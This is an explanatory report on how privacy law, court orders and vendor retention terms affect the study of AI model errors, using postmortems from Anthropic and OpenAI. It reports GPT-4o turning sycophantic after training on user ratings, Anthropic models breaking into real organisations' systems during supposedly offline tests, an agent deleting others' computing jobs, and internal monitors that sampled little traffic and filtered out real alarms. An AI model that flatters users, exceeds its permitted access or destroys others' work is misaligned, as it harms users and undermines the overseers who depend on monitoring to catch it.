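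The exception for rated conversations can leave vendors with an unrepresentative sample for studying errors. When users leave training on, a vendor can compare the conversations they rated with the many they didn't, but when users opt out, the rated conversations may be the only ones it can use to study or improve answers. As with any feedback, complaints will cover only the mistakes that users noticed. The rated conversations may also contain relatively little sensitive material, because someone who opted out to protect her medical history has good reason not to rate a conversation if she knows that doing so lets the vendor use it.

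Users can also rate a wrong answer positively. The patient wanted to hear that she could take ibuprofen, and the chatbot gave her a clear and friendly answer, so she might well have pressed thumbs up.

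## Laws that forbid keeping records and laws that require them

The patient could change her chatbot's settings, and the hospital could negotiate its contract with the vendor, but neither can opt out of the laws on health records. In the European Union (EU), data-protection law pushes companies to keep less text and delete it sooner, while the newer AI Act will require some of them to keep logs for at least six months. In the United States, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, and later to hand over millions of other chats.

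### The hospital decides and the vendor follows instructions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to any information about an identifiable person, so it covers nearly everything in the summary that got the blood thinner wrong. Its purpose limitation rule requires an organisation to specify why it collects personal data and bars later uses that are incompatible with that purpose. Data minimisation restricts the organisation to processing only the data it needs for that purpose, and storage limitation requires it to delete the data or remove the identities once it no longer needs the data for that purpose. The regulation sets no fixed retention period, so a vendor that keeps logs for 30 days must be able to justify that length of time.

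An engineer who already knows that summaries contain errors about blood thinners can satisfy these rules fairly easily by naming the fault, the text needed to investigate it and a date for deletion. Searching for silent errors makes the rules harder to satisfy, because a vendor would want to keep a lot of text before knowing what was wrong with any of it, and a regulator would probably not accept "we might find something" as a specified purpose.

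The GDPR also separates the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from the processor, which handles the data on the controller's documented instructions. When a hospital sends records to a model, the hospital is normally the controller and the vendor its processor. If the vendor decides to use the records for its own purposes, Article 28 treats it as a controller for that use. The vendor then needs its own legal basis, and the hospital needs one for sharing the records with it.

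A vendor that searched the hospital's 30-day log for medication mistakes so that it could fix its next commercial model would be serving its own purpose. That would put it outside its role as processor, even if patients benefited. Checking for misuse raises a similar problem, because the vendor is enforcing its own rules. Vendors can deal with this by including misuse checks in the service that the customer instructs them to provide. They could also include checks of the system's answers, but only if the hospital wanted them.

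### Legal bases for an error study

Any use of personal data needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6 of the GDPR. A vendor studying errors would most likely rely on legitimate interest. It must have a real interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh its own. A vendor could plausibly use this basis to study why its model writes bad job adverts.

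Health data are harder to use. Article 9 bans the use of special categories of data, which include data on health, religion and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. A company's legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions.

The easiest solution is for the hospital to stay in charge and instruct the vendor to compare a sample of summaries with the underlying records and report back. Article 9 could permit this because it allows the use of health data to provide care and manage health services, under a duty of secrecy. The vendor's engineers would learn, for example, that the model misreads records containing two medication lists, which is not personal data. It is less certain how far they could reuse the same records to develop a fix for all their customers, because at some point they would no longer be working on the hospital's behalf.

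With patients' explicit consent, the vendor could study the records for itself. But the hospital would have to ask people who are ill and may feel unable to refuse, and any of them could withdraw consent later. Patients who take the most medications might also be the least able to answer. A separate exception covers scientific research, but it depends on EU or national legislation, so a vendor might face different conditions in France and Germany.

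The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, but anonymising a record is a use of it that the hospital has to authorise. Clinical notes are also difficult to anonymise, because a rare disease and the name of a small town may identify a patient even after software has removed her name.

When the patient asks a chatbot about ibuprofen at home, the vendor is the controller and can set its own purposes for using her data. This gives it more freedom with consumer chats than with the hospital's records. But the ban on using health data applies to both, so the vendor still needs an exception for the health data in her question.

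### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package of November 2025. A new Article 88c would confirm that organisations may rely on legitimate interest to train, test and validate AI systems, according to *The Digital Omnibus*, a summary by the law firm Loyens & Loeff. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* describes the change as also covering the operation of AI systems. An error study is a form of testing, so the article would remove some of the doubt about using ordinary personal data for one.

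The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, published its position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). It kept the AI provision, now numbered 88bis. The privacy campaign group noyb strongly objects, arguing in *AI* (2026) that the text would presume in companies' favour whenever they use data "in the context of AI", and that the safeguards the Council added only refer to duties that apply anyway. If noyb is right, vendors could search consumer chats for wrong answers with much less legal risk. They could also use the chats for many other purposes, such as building new products, because on noyb's reading the provision doesn't distinguish these from checking a model.

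The hospital's records would probably be less affected. A legal basis doesn't entitle a vendor to data that its contract puts off limits, and using health data would still require a separate exception. The Omnibus includes one for developing and operating AI systems, and the Council added safeguards to it, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The Commission drafted that exception mainly for sensitive data that end up in a dataset despite efforts to keep them out, and a hospital's summaries don't really fit that description.

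The Council's text on pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces the name, builds on a case in which an EU agency coded comments from a failed bank's shareholders and creditors before sending them to the consultancy Deloitte. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that such data would remain personal for the controller and its processors, but might not be personal for an independent recipient with no reasonable means of identifying anyone. The GDPR might therefore not apply to a university laboratory that received coded summaries to study their errors, even though it would still apply to the vendor whose model wrote them. The hospital would still have to be allowed to send the summaries.

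None of this is law yet. The European Parliament must agree on its own position before it can negotiate with the Council, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

### American health records

In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) governs records held by hospitals, most other healthcare providers and insurers. A vendor that handles patient records for a hospital becomes its "business associate" and must sign a business associate agreement. It may use the records only as the agreement permits or the law requires. A vendor that wants to use the records to develop its own products faces much the same obstacle as a processor in Europe.

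HIPAA is more permissive about combining records. An agreement can let a business associate pool records from several hospitals to analyse their operations for them, and those operations include quality assessment. A vendor could in principle compare medication errors across 20 hospitals on their behalf, but it probably could not then use the same records to improve the model it sells to everyone.

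The agreement can also let the vendor de-identify records, after which HIPAA no longer applies to them. The vendor must either remove 18 kinds of identifier or have an expert determine that the risk of identification is very small. The first method is mechanical and popular, but it reduces every date relating to the patient to the year, even when the full date would explain a mix-up between two medication lists.

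A hospital can give a manufacturer patient details when reporting a safety problem with a product regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), without asking the patient. This covers pacemakers and some diagnostic software. A general-purpose language model is not normally an FDA-regulated product, so a hospital telling a vendor that its model named the wrong blood thinner would have to rely on their agreement instead.

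HIPAA does not usually cover a patient's own conversation with a chatbot about ibuprofen, because the company running the chatbot is not acting for a hospital or an insurer. The company's privacy policy and consumer laws apply instead.

### Lawyers and bankers

Professional secrecy can be stricter than data-protection law because it covers information about companies as well as people. In a July 2024 ethics opinion, the American Bar Association advised lawyers to get a client's informed consent before entering information about the case into an AI tool that learns from its users' input, and said a general clause in the engagement letter would not be enough. In Germany, a lawyer or doctor who reveals a secret without authority commits a crime. They may share secrets with outside service providers, but only as far as the service requires. A vendor's study of its own errors would be hard to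 fit within that limit.

Swiss law likewise makes it a crime for bank staff to disclose customers' secrets. Banks and brokers must also keep extensive records. American brokers, for example, must keep business communications for at least three years. So a broker that uses a model to write to clients may have to store the text but have good reason to keep the vendor from storing it.

The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* calls retention by vendors "awkward to sign off" under the GDPR and the rules on health and financial records. That description seems fair. These laws rarely forbid a vendor from storing text for a few weeks, but a hospital's or bank's lawyers have to justify the storage, and refusing it is usually easier.

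### The AI Act's logs

The EU's AI Act requires some records that a cautious lawyer might prefer not to keep. Its main logging duties apply to high-risk systems, which include software that screens job applicants, scores people's credit or helps the police assess evidence. The "provider" is the company that puts the system on the market, or into service, under its own name, and the "deployer" is the organisation that uses it.

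| Article | Who must act | Duty | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically | Throughout the system's life |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control | At least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the automatic logs under its control; monitor the system; report risks and serious incidents | Logs for at least six months; serious incidents immediately |
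| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use | Throughout the system's life |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities | Normally 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for some widespread or infrastructure incidents |

The duty to keep logs conflicts with the GDPR less than it appears to. A legal duty to keep a log is itself a legal basis for keeping it, and the six-month minimum does not apply where data-protection law provides otherwise. Because Articles 19 and 26 apply only to logs under a company's control, a hospital could keep its own log while using a vendor with zero data retention.

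However, the log might not contain the mistake. Article 12 requires systems to log events that help identify risks and monitor the system, but for most systems it doesn't specify that these include the prompt and the output. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where the log must include the input that produced a match. A summary system could perhaps comply by recording only the time, the model version and any software failure, and nobody could find the wrong blood thinner in that log.

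The hospital's system may also fall outside these articles. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes emergency triage but not summarising records. Software can also be high-risk as a medical device, and whether it is one depends largely on the use its maker intends. A summariser sold as an aid to diagnosis would probably be a medical device, while one sold as an administrative tool might not be, even though a doctor could rely on either in the same way.

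The part of the Omnibus that deals with the AI Act became law in July 2026. The National Law Review reported that month that the change postponed the Act's high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety certification, which can include medical devices.

### Whether the hospital's log reaches the vendor

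A deployer does not have to send its logs to the provider. Article 26 requires it to monitor the system, inform the provider "where relevant", and report a risk or serious incident when it finds one. Article 72 requires the provider to collect performance data systematically, but describes it as data that deployers "may" provide. A provider that wants the deployer's logs has to ask for them in the contract.

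Even a log that reached the provider might not reach the model's vendor. If a software company built the summariser on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic and sold it under its own name, that company is the provider and the model's vendor is its supplier. The Act requires a written agreement under which the supplier gives the provider the information and technical access it needs, but it does not require the provider to report errors back to the supplier. A hospital that builds the system itself becomes both provider and deployer, and would owe its reports mostly to itself and the authorities.

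Since August 2025, vendors of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to track serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office, but they can report only what they hear about. If the patient has a serious bleed and somebody connects it to the summary, it could count as a serious incident, although for a medical device, physical harm would be reported mainly under the older device-safety rules. If the doctor attributes the bleed to bad luck, no deadline in the Act starts to run.

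Police forces may withhold more, because Article 72's duty to collect performance data does not cover "sensitive operational data" of law-enforcement authorities, meaning data whose disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings. Article 26 has the same exclusion for deployers' reports. The exclusion protects those proceedings, but it also covers errors that can put an innocent person in prison. If a face-recognition system picks out the wrong man during an open investigation, the police must still keep the logs under their control, but the maker may never see the images that would explain the mistake.

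### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023, alleging that they had built their models using its articles without permission. The newspaper and other publishers who joined the litigation wanted ChatGPT's outputs as evidence, but OpenAI was routinely deleting some of them.

In January 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, refused to make OpenAI preserve everything, but asked whether it could set apart or anonymise the chats users had asked it to delete. OpenAI cited its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world, and by May it still had not told her whether it would keep such chats without an order. On 13 May she ordered the company to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even where a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright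 Infringement Litigation*).

According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and ordinary API traffic, but not the Enterprise and Edu plans. It also didn't affect traffic under zero data retention, because OpenAI had no stored text to preserve and the order didn't require it to start storing any. If two hospitals had sent the same patient's record to the same model that summer, one on default terms and the other under zero data retention, OpenAI would have had to keep the first hospital's copy indefinitely and would have had no copy from the second.

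OpenAI stored the preserved data in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could access, and only to meet legal obligations. The order therefore produced a large archive of conversations, some of which presumably contained mistakes about medicines, but engineers could not search it for wrong answers or use it to measure quality.

OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025 under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to website domains that the publishers had identified, wherever the users were. In October 2025,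 OpenAI said it still held data from April to September 2025.

### Twenty million conversations

The publishers also wanted to read conversations that OpenAI had kept anyway. It had tens of billions, according to *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), an account of the dispute on the legal blog Data Privacy and Security Insider. In July 2025 the publishers asked for 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million with identifying details removed, and they accepted. In October OpenAI proposed instead to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. In November Wang ordered it to hand over all 20 million.

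In its *Memorandum of Law* (2025), OpenAI called handing over 20 million conversations one of the largest transfers of private personal information a federal court had ever ordered. It argued that, by the publishers' own estimate, at most 0.006% of the conversations, or about 1,200, might support their claim that ChatGPT recited articles word for word.

District judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. He found that the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a confidentiality order protected users sufficiently. He also noted that users had given OpenAI their conversations voluntarily, and accepted that chats unrelated to the publishers could matter to OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair. The law did not require Wang to choose the least intrusive method. Data Privacy and Security Insider adds a practical argument in favour of full production.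 If one side controls the search tool, the other can't check whether the search missed anything.

According to the law firm Anderson Kill, the sample covered December 2022 to November 2024 and left out temporary, deleted and Enterprise chats. So the conversations OpenAI handed over were ones it had stored in the normal way.

According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*, the publishers wanted experts to measure, among other things, how often ChatGPT made up material and attributed it to a newspaper. The publishers could check such an answer against their own archives, but the experts would struggle to check the advice on ibuprofen without knowing what else the patient was taking. The confidentiality order also limits what the experts can tell anyone about the conversations they read.

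In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations, which Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, describe as recently discovered. The conversations date from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Old logs are valuable to both plaintiffs and engineers because they show how the system behaved before somebody fixed it.

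The two sides still disagree about whether OpenAI kept what it should have. In July the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI, accusing it of deleting logs and concealing that it had tools to search them, according to *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* (Law360). In a statement quoted in *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026), OpenAI called the allegations false and said the publishers were invading the privacy of people with no part in the case. *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI also denied breaking the preservation order. The court had not yet ruled on summary judgment in early November, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

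### Why customers prefer that the vendor keep nothing

A court can also make conversations public. On 3 December 2026, federal judge Jacqueline Scott Corley in California refused to seal most of the ChatGPT conversations quoted in lawsuits over the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). She allowed the parties to black out instructions for making weapons and one name. She rejected OpenAI's arguments based on a Canadian police investigation, an American law on stored communications, and privacy in British Columbia.

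The case involves both misuse and bad answers. OpenAI had closed the attacker's account in June 2025 for breaking its rules on violent content, but decided that the conversations did not meet its threshold for telling the police. The plaintiffs say it should have warned the police. According to Infobae, the judge said another central issue was how ChatGPT responded to a user who presented herself as a minor with mental health problems. The plaintiffs would have found it much harder to argue about the misuse or the answers if the text had not been stored.

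A hospital's lawyer could reasonably conclude from these cases that a promise of confidentiality protects data less than keeping no log does. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, argued similarly in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025) that OpenAI wouldn't collect so much data if it really cared about privacy. Data Privacy and Security Insider advises organisations to specify in their contracts what a vendor keeps and for how long.

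Even with zero data retention, the patient's lawyers could demand the hospital's own logs if she sued over the blood thinner. If the hospital had none, her lawyers couldn't read the prompt, but the hospital also couldn't use it to show that it had sent the model the right medication list.

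## What reading logs has revealed about errors, and what it has missed

A stored log can prove what a model wrote, but a reader can recognize only some kinds of mistakes from it.

Some faults are visible in the text alone, such as an English summary that switches to Thai mid-sentence or a program that lacks a closing bracket. Fairly simple software can detect these faults while the response is still in memory and keep only a count, so a vendor doesn't need a log to know that something has gone wrong. With a log, an engineer can also look at the failed requests, see what they have in common and work out when the trouble started.

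Other faults come to light only when somebody checks the answer against a public source. A chatbot may cite a court case that never took place, or tell a patient that ibuprofen is safe with her blood thinner. Both answers can read well, but a legal database or a drug reference would show that they are wrong. A vendor could run such checks before sending an answer if it already knew what to check. A log lets it check later, so an engineer who learns in May that the model invents court cases can search April's answers for more of them.

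The hardest faults to find are those that can be recognised only from the customer's own information or from what happens afterwards. A well-drafted contract clause may still give away something the client wanted to keep. A dose may look normal to anyone who doesn't know that the patient's kidneys are failing. A log helps if the necessary information happens to be in the prompt. If the hospital's software sent a medication list that included the blood thinner, anyone who compared the prompt with the summary would find the contradiction. If it sent an out-of-date list, the two would agree, and the log would contain no sign of a mistake. The log also wouldn't record that the patient had a stroke a month later.

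Vendors sometimes publish accounts of failures, called postmortems. A few give enough detail to judge whether reading conversations helped, or would have helped.

### Three bugs in Claude, August 2025

In early August 2025, users began complaining that Claude's answers had got worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company couldn't at first distinguish these complaints from the normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent, and found three separate bugs in the systems that run the model. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google and also sells it through the Amazon and Google clouds, so a bug could affect some users and not others.

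On 5 August, Anthropic's system began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for an upcoming version that could take in a million tokens at once (tokens are the words and word fragments that models read and write). At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased the misrouting, which peaked at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted. After one request went to a wrong server, the follow-ups would probably go there too, so one programmer could get bad answers repeatedly while a colleague noticed nothing. Resellers' customers were mostly unaffected, with misrouting peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and affecting less than 0.0004% on Google's platform.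 Anthropic began deploying a fix on 4 September and finished on 18 September.

From 25 August, a faulty setting on the servers that use Google's chips caused Claude to produce tokens that made no sense in context. An English answer might contain a Thai greeting, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change.

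The remaining bug was harder to identify. To generate text, a model gives each possible next token a probability and picks one at random from the more likely candidates. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that on Google's chips the most probable token sometimes dropped out of the candidates. Some steps of the calculation used more precise numbers than others, so they could rank different tokens highest. Anthropic added a workaround. In late August 2025 (the postmortem gives both the 25th and the 26th), Anthropic corrected the precision problem and removed the workaround. The workaround had also been hiding a defect in Google's compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for the chip. A shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together.

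This failure could come and go depending on which operation had run just before, or on whether an engineer had turned on debugging tools. The same prompt might work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on 4 September. It did the same for Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing user reports that fitted the pattern. According to *Model output quality* (2025), the incident log on its status page, the company announced that day that it had found the causes. Anthropic never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. The postmortem doesn't give the share of traffic affected by this bug or by the stray characters.

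Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks (standard sets of tasks), safety tests, spot checks and a trial release to a small group. These missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still completes the task. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's seemingly routine change to the traffic.

Anthropic also blamed its own privacy controls, which limit how and when engineers can open users' conversations, particularly those not submitted as feedback. The company wrote that this "prevents engineers from examining the problematic interactions needed to identify or reproduce bugs". That is direct evidence that a privacy restriction can make ordinary errors harder to fix. The restriction was on human review, and it would have applied even to conversations that Anthropic was storing.

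Anthropic did not estimate how much time it lost to the controls, and described its reliance on "noisy evaluations" as the more fundamental problem. In a noisy test, scores vary so much by chance that a real decline is hard to see.

Reading conversations would probably have helped with some of the bugs more than others. An engineer reading a misrouted conversation would have seen a poor answer but not the reason for it. Anyone who compared the length of each request with the server that handled it would have found the misrouting, and both are metadata. With the compiler bug, a saved conversation could have proved that something went wrong, but an engineer who reran the prompt might well have got a good answer. Reading conversations would have helped most with the stray characters, but even there software could have searched for Thai in replies to English prompts without showing anyone the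 text. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. It also promised to run quality tests continuously on its live systems and to build better tools for investigating users' reports without sacrificing privacy.

### Claude Code, spring 2026

Users reported a decline in Claude Code the following spring, and Anthropic again struggled at first to distinguish the reports from ordinary variation. Fortune (2026) reported that some customers had cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three product changes, none of which affected the company's API.

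One was a deliberate choice. On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning Claude did before answering, because long pauses made the program appear frozen. In its tests, the change had made answers slightly less intelligent and waits much shorter. Users disliked the change, and Anthropic reversed it on 7 April. Reading logs would have added little, since the company already knew that quality would fall slightly and had misjudged how much users would mind.

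The second was a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that Claude can see why it made each edit. On 26 March, Anthropic tried to save users money by discarding old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the program kept discarding it at every turn for the rest of the session, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments, one only inside Anthropic, made the bug hard to reproduce, and the company took more than a week to confirm the cause. It released a fix on 10 April.

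This bug probably left traces in the metadata as well. Each affected request also failed to use the cache, so it took more computation to process, and Anthropic believes this explains why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. Usage statistics can show a rise in such failures after idle periods without anyone reading a conversation. The bug was also visible in the program's code. Opus 4.7 found it when Anthropic later gave the model the faulty change and the related code, although Opus 4.6 did not.

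Lastly, on 16 April, Anthropic told Claude to use at most 25 words between actions and normally at most 100 in a final answer. Weeks of testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from Claude's instructions to see what each one did. One test showed that the new instruction lowered performance by 3%, and Anthropic withdrew it on 20 April. A decline that small would be almost impossible to notice by reading logs, because most of the answers would still be good.

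Anthropic said users made it possible to find these problems by sending sessions through the feedback command and posting reproducible examples online. It did not mention privacy controls as an obstacle, though it had in the 2025 postmortem. The main remedies also concern testing. Anthropic will have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code and will run a broad set of tests on every change to the program's instructions.

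Voluntary reports worked because thousands of people were running the same software, with the same faults. A few detailed reports could lead to a repair for everyone, including companies whose privacy terms stopped them from sending any. But a hospital whose own software cuts off long medication lists can't count on another customer to report the problem.

### A model that flattered its users

OpenAI missed a fault in April 2025 even though people inside the company had noticed signs of it. On 24 and 25 April, it released an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. As well as flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update came to be released.

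OpenAI had tested the model on fixed sets of tasks, with generally good results. It had also run an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. The users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use suggested that they liked the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each model before release, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it put the users' reactions ahead of the testers' doubts.

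The ratings had also helped cause the problem. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used to reward the model during training, and OpenAI thinks this weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Willison (2025), a blog post by a software developer, quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". If the patient gave the advice on ibuprofen a thumbs up, training on her rating would encourage the model to repeat the mistake with other patients.

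After the release, OpenAI watched early usage and feedback for two days. By Sunday 27 April it had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Privacy terms don't explain the mistake. OpenAI could store ordinary consumer chats and train on those of users who hadn't opted out, and its testers could freely read the conversations they had produced. But it had no measure that could distinguish a pleasing answer from a good one. Sycophancy can also be hard to judge from a transcript, because encouraging someone to leave a job may be good or terrible advice depending on facts that aren't in the chat.

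The OpenAI safety tests that could stop a release dealt mostly with malicious users. The company used its tests for hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up, more to track progress than to block a launch. It has since promised to treat hallucination and similar faults as reasons to withhold a model. It also acknowledged that it hadn't focused on how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Aggregate analysis could have revealed that trend, but not whether the advice was good.

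### Eleven months of contractor traffic

Anthropic employs contractors through outside companies to talk with its models and judge the answers. The company disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report that the classifiers designed to block help with biological weapons did not run on these conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged.

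This was a failure to watch for misuse, and it is little evidence of whether the answers were right. Customer privacy terms didn't keep Anthropic from reading these conversations, because the people in them were working for its suppliers and it had kept the transcripts. Since their job was to judge answers, Anthropic may have examined this text more closely for quality than most. But its previous report, in February 2026, hadn't treated the contractor platforms as a source of risk, and a missing list of alarms looks much like a period with few alarms.

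Once Anthropic knew about the gap, it had Claude Sonnet 5 check all the stored text the contractors had written and flag harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts, and all but 62 of them came from Anthropic's own teams or from people deliberately testing the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 from the tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Without the transcripts, Anthropic could not have done this review, because it also lacked the classifier results that vendors normally keep under zero data retention. Anthropic still concluded that there were more likely to be "other, similar issues unknown to us".

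In a similar lapse that came to light that summer, Anthropic's models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests that should not have had internet access. Members of Congress noted in a letter published by Casar's office that, by Anthropic's own account, the earliest incident took place in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing the transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on the August document, cites the delay as a reason to doubt the company's assurance that its monitoring would notice a model seriously misbehaving.

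The volume of text explains part of the delay. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the same document, describes software that checks samples of Anthropic's internal traffic and passes about 50 cases a week to researchers. The software sampled only 0.2% of one broad category of traffic, which included the cybersecurity incidents, according to the blogger. It also has to filter out false alarms before a person looks, and thezvi points out that in two instances this filtering removed most of the genuine alarms. Anthropic later extended the monitoring to most other internal use of AI agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

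ai.rud.is describes another incident, in which an AI agent deleted a large number of computing jobs belonging to others. Anthropic had no monitoring record because it did not log the usage of the employee who started the agent. Staff learned of the deletion from the damage. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but can't confirm this without a log.

### Access, attention and ground truth

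The main obstacle differed from case to case. In the table, "ground truth" means reliable information about what the right answer was.

| Case | Vendor's access to the text | Main obstacle | Value of more access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, misrouted requests | Restricted for engineers | Noisy tests; nobody linked the complaints to the traffic change | Small |
| Claude, stray characters | Restricted for engineers | No automatic check for them | Considerable |
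| Claude, compiler bug | Restricted for engineers | Erratic failures that engineers could not reliably reproduce | Moderate |
| Claude Code | Sessions that users reported | Narrow tests; staff used different versions | Small beyond the reported sessions |
| ChatGPT, sycophancy | Wide | Misleading measures; some ground truth outside the chat | Small |
| Anthropic's contractors | Full transcripts | Attention; the missing classifier results went unnoticed | None for noticing the gap; the transcripts were essential afterwards |

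The last column is a judgement, and the vendors might disagree with parts of it. Anthropic in particular knows how many hours its engineers spent trying to reproduce bugs that a few conversations might have explained. It also had a reason to mention privacy, which is a more flattering explanation for a slow repair than poor testing. But it admitted to poor testing too.

These cases probably understate the value of access for errors like the wrong blood thinner. A vendor can write a postmortem only about a fault that somebody noticed, and most of the faults here either annoyed many users at once or caused visible damage. Suppose a model regularly drops a drug when a record contains two medication lists. Few doctors would complain about such a silent error. A vendor that could compare a few thousand prompts with their summaries could find the pattern, because the prompts would include the missing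 drug. Tests on invented records would reveal it only if somebody had already thought to include two medication lists.

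## Whether the most consequential uses are the hidden ones

The concern is that privacy terms hide AI use in hospitals, banks and armies, where a wrong answer can kill someone or cause large financial losses, and leave vendors to judge their models from less consequential chats. Customers' demands and court filings partly support this concern, but OpenAI's figures on suicidal ChatGPT users suggest that the chats vendors can see also include high-stakes uses.

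### Banks, hospitals and law firms

When Anthropic introduced its 30-day retention rule for Covered Models in June 2026, many customers in regulated industries found the models difficult to use. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the company then worked on an alternative with more than 100 customers in fields including finance, healthcare, law, telecoms, retail and the public sector. It also consulted every American bank whose failure could threaten the world's financial system. OpenAI describes similar customers, who hold financial records, health data, confidential business plans and unpublished research.

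These customers want to prevent disclosure, which is a different harm from a wrong answer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* quotes the head of a centre for big banks' security chiefs on what eight of its members worked out with Anthropic. He lists who holds the data and the keys, what automated review can see, and when a person may look, but not whether the model's answers were right.

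Secrecy is only a rough guide to how much harm an error would do. A law firm's draft merger announcement could do great damage if it leaked, but a comma misplaced by the model would do almost none. An engineer who asks about the load on a public footbridge may have nothing to hide, but people could die if the answer is wrong. A patient's medication list is both secret and dangerous to get wrong. A bank that turns on zero data retention (ZDR) for the whole organisation hides trivial uses, such as writing canteen menus, along with consequential ones, such as credit decisions.

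If customers can't keep their use hidden from the vendor, they may not use the system at all. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models because storing the data would break privacy rules. That probably overstates the law, but a cautious compliance department would have rejected the models anyway. One customer told Anthropic that the new safeguards would let it use AI in sensitive parts of its business that had been off limits. Nobody had done that work with the model on ordinary terms, so no log of it exists.

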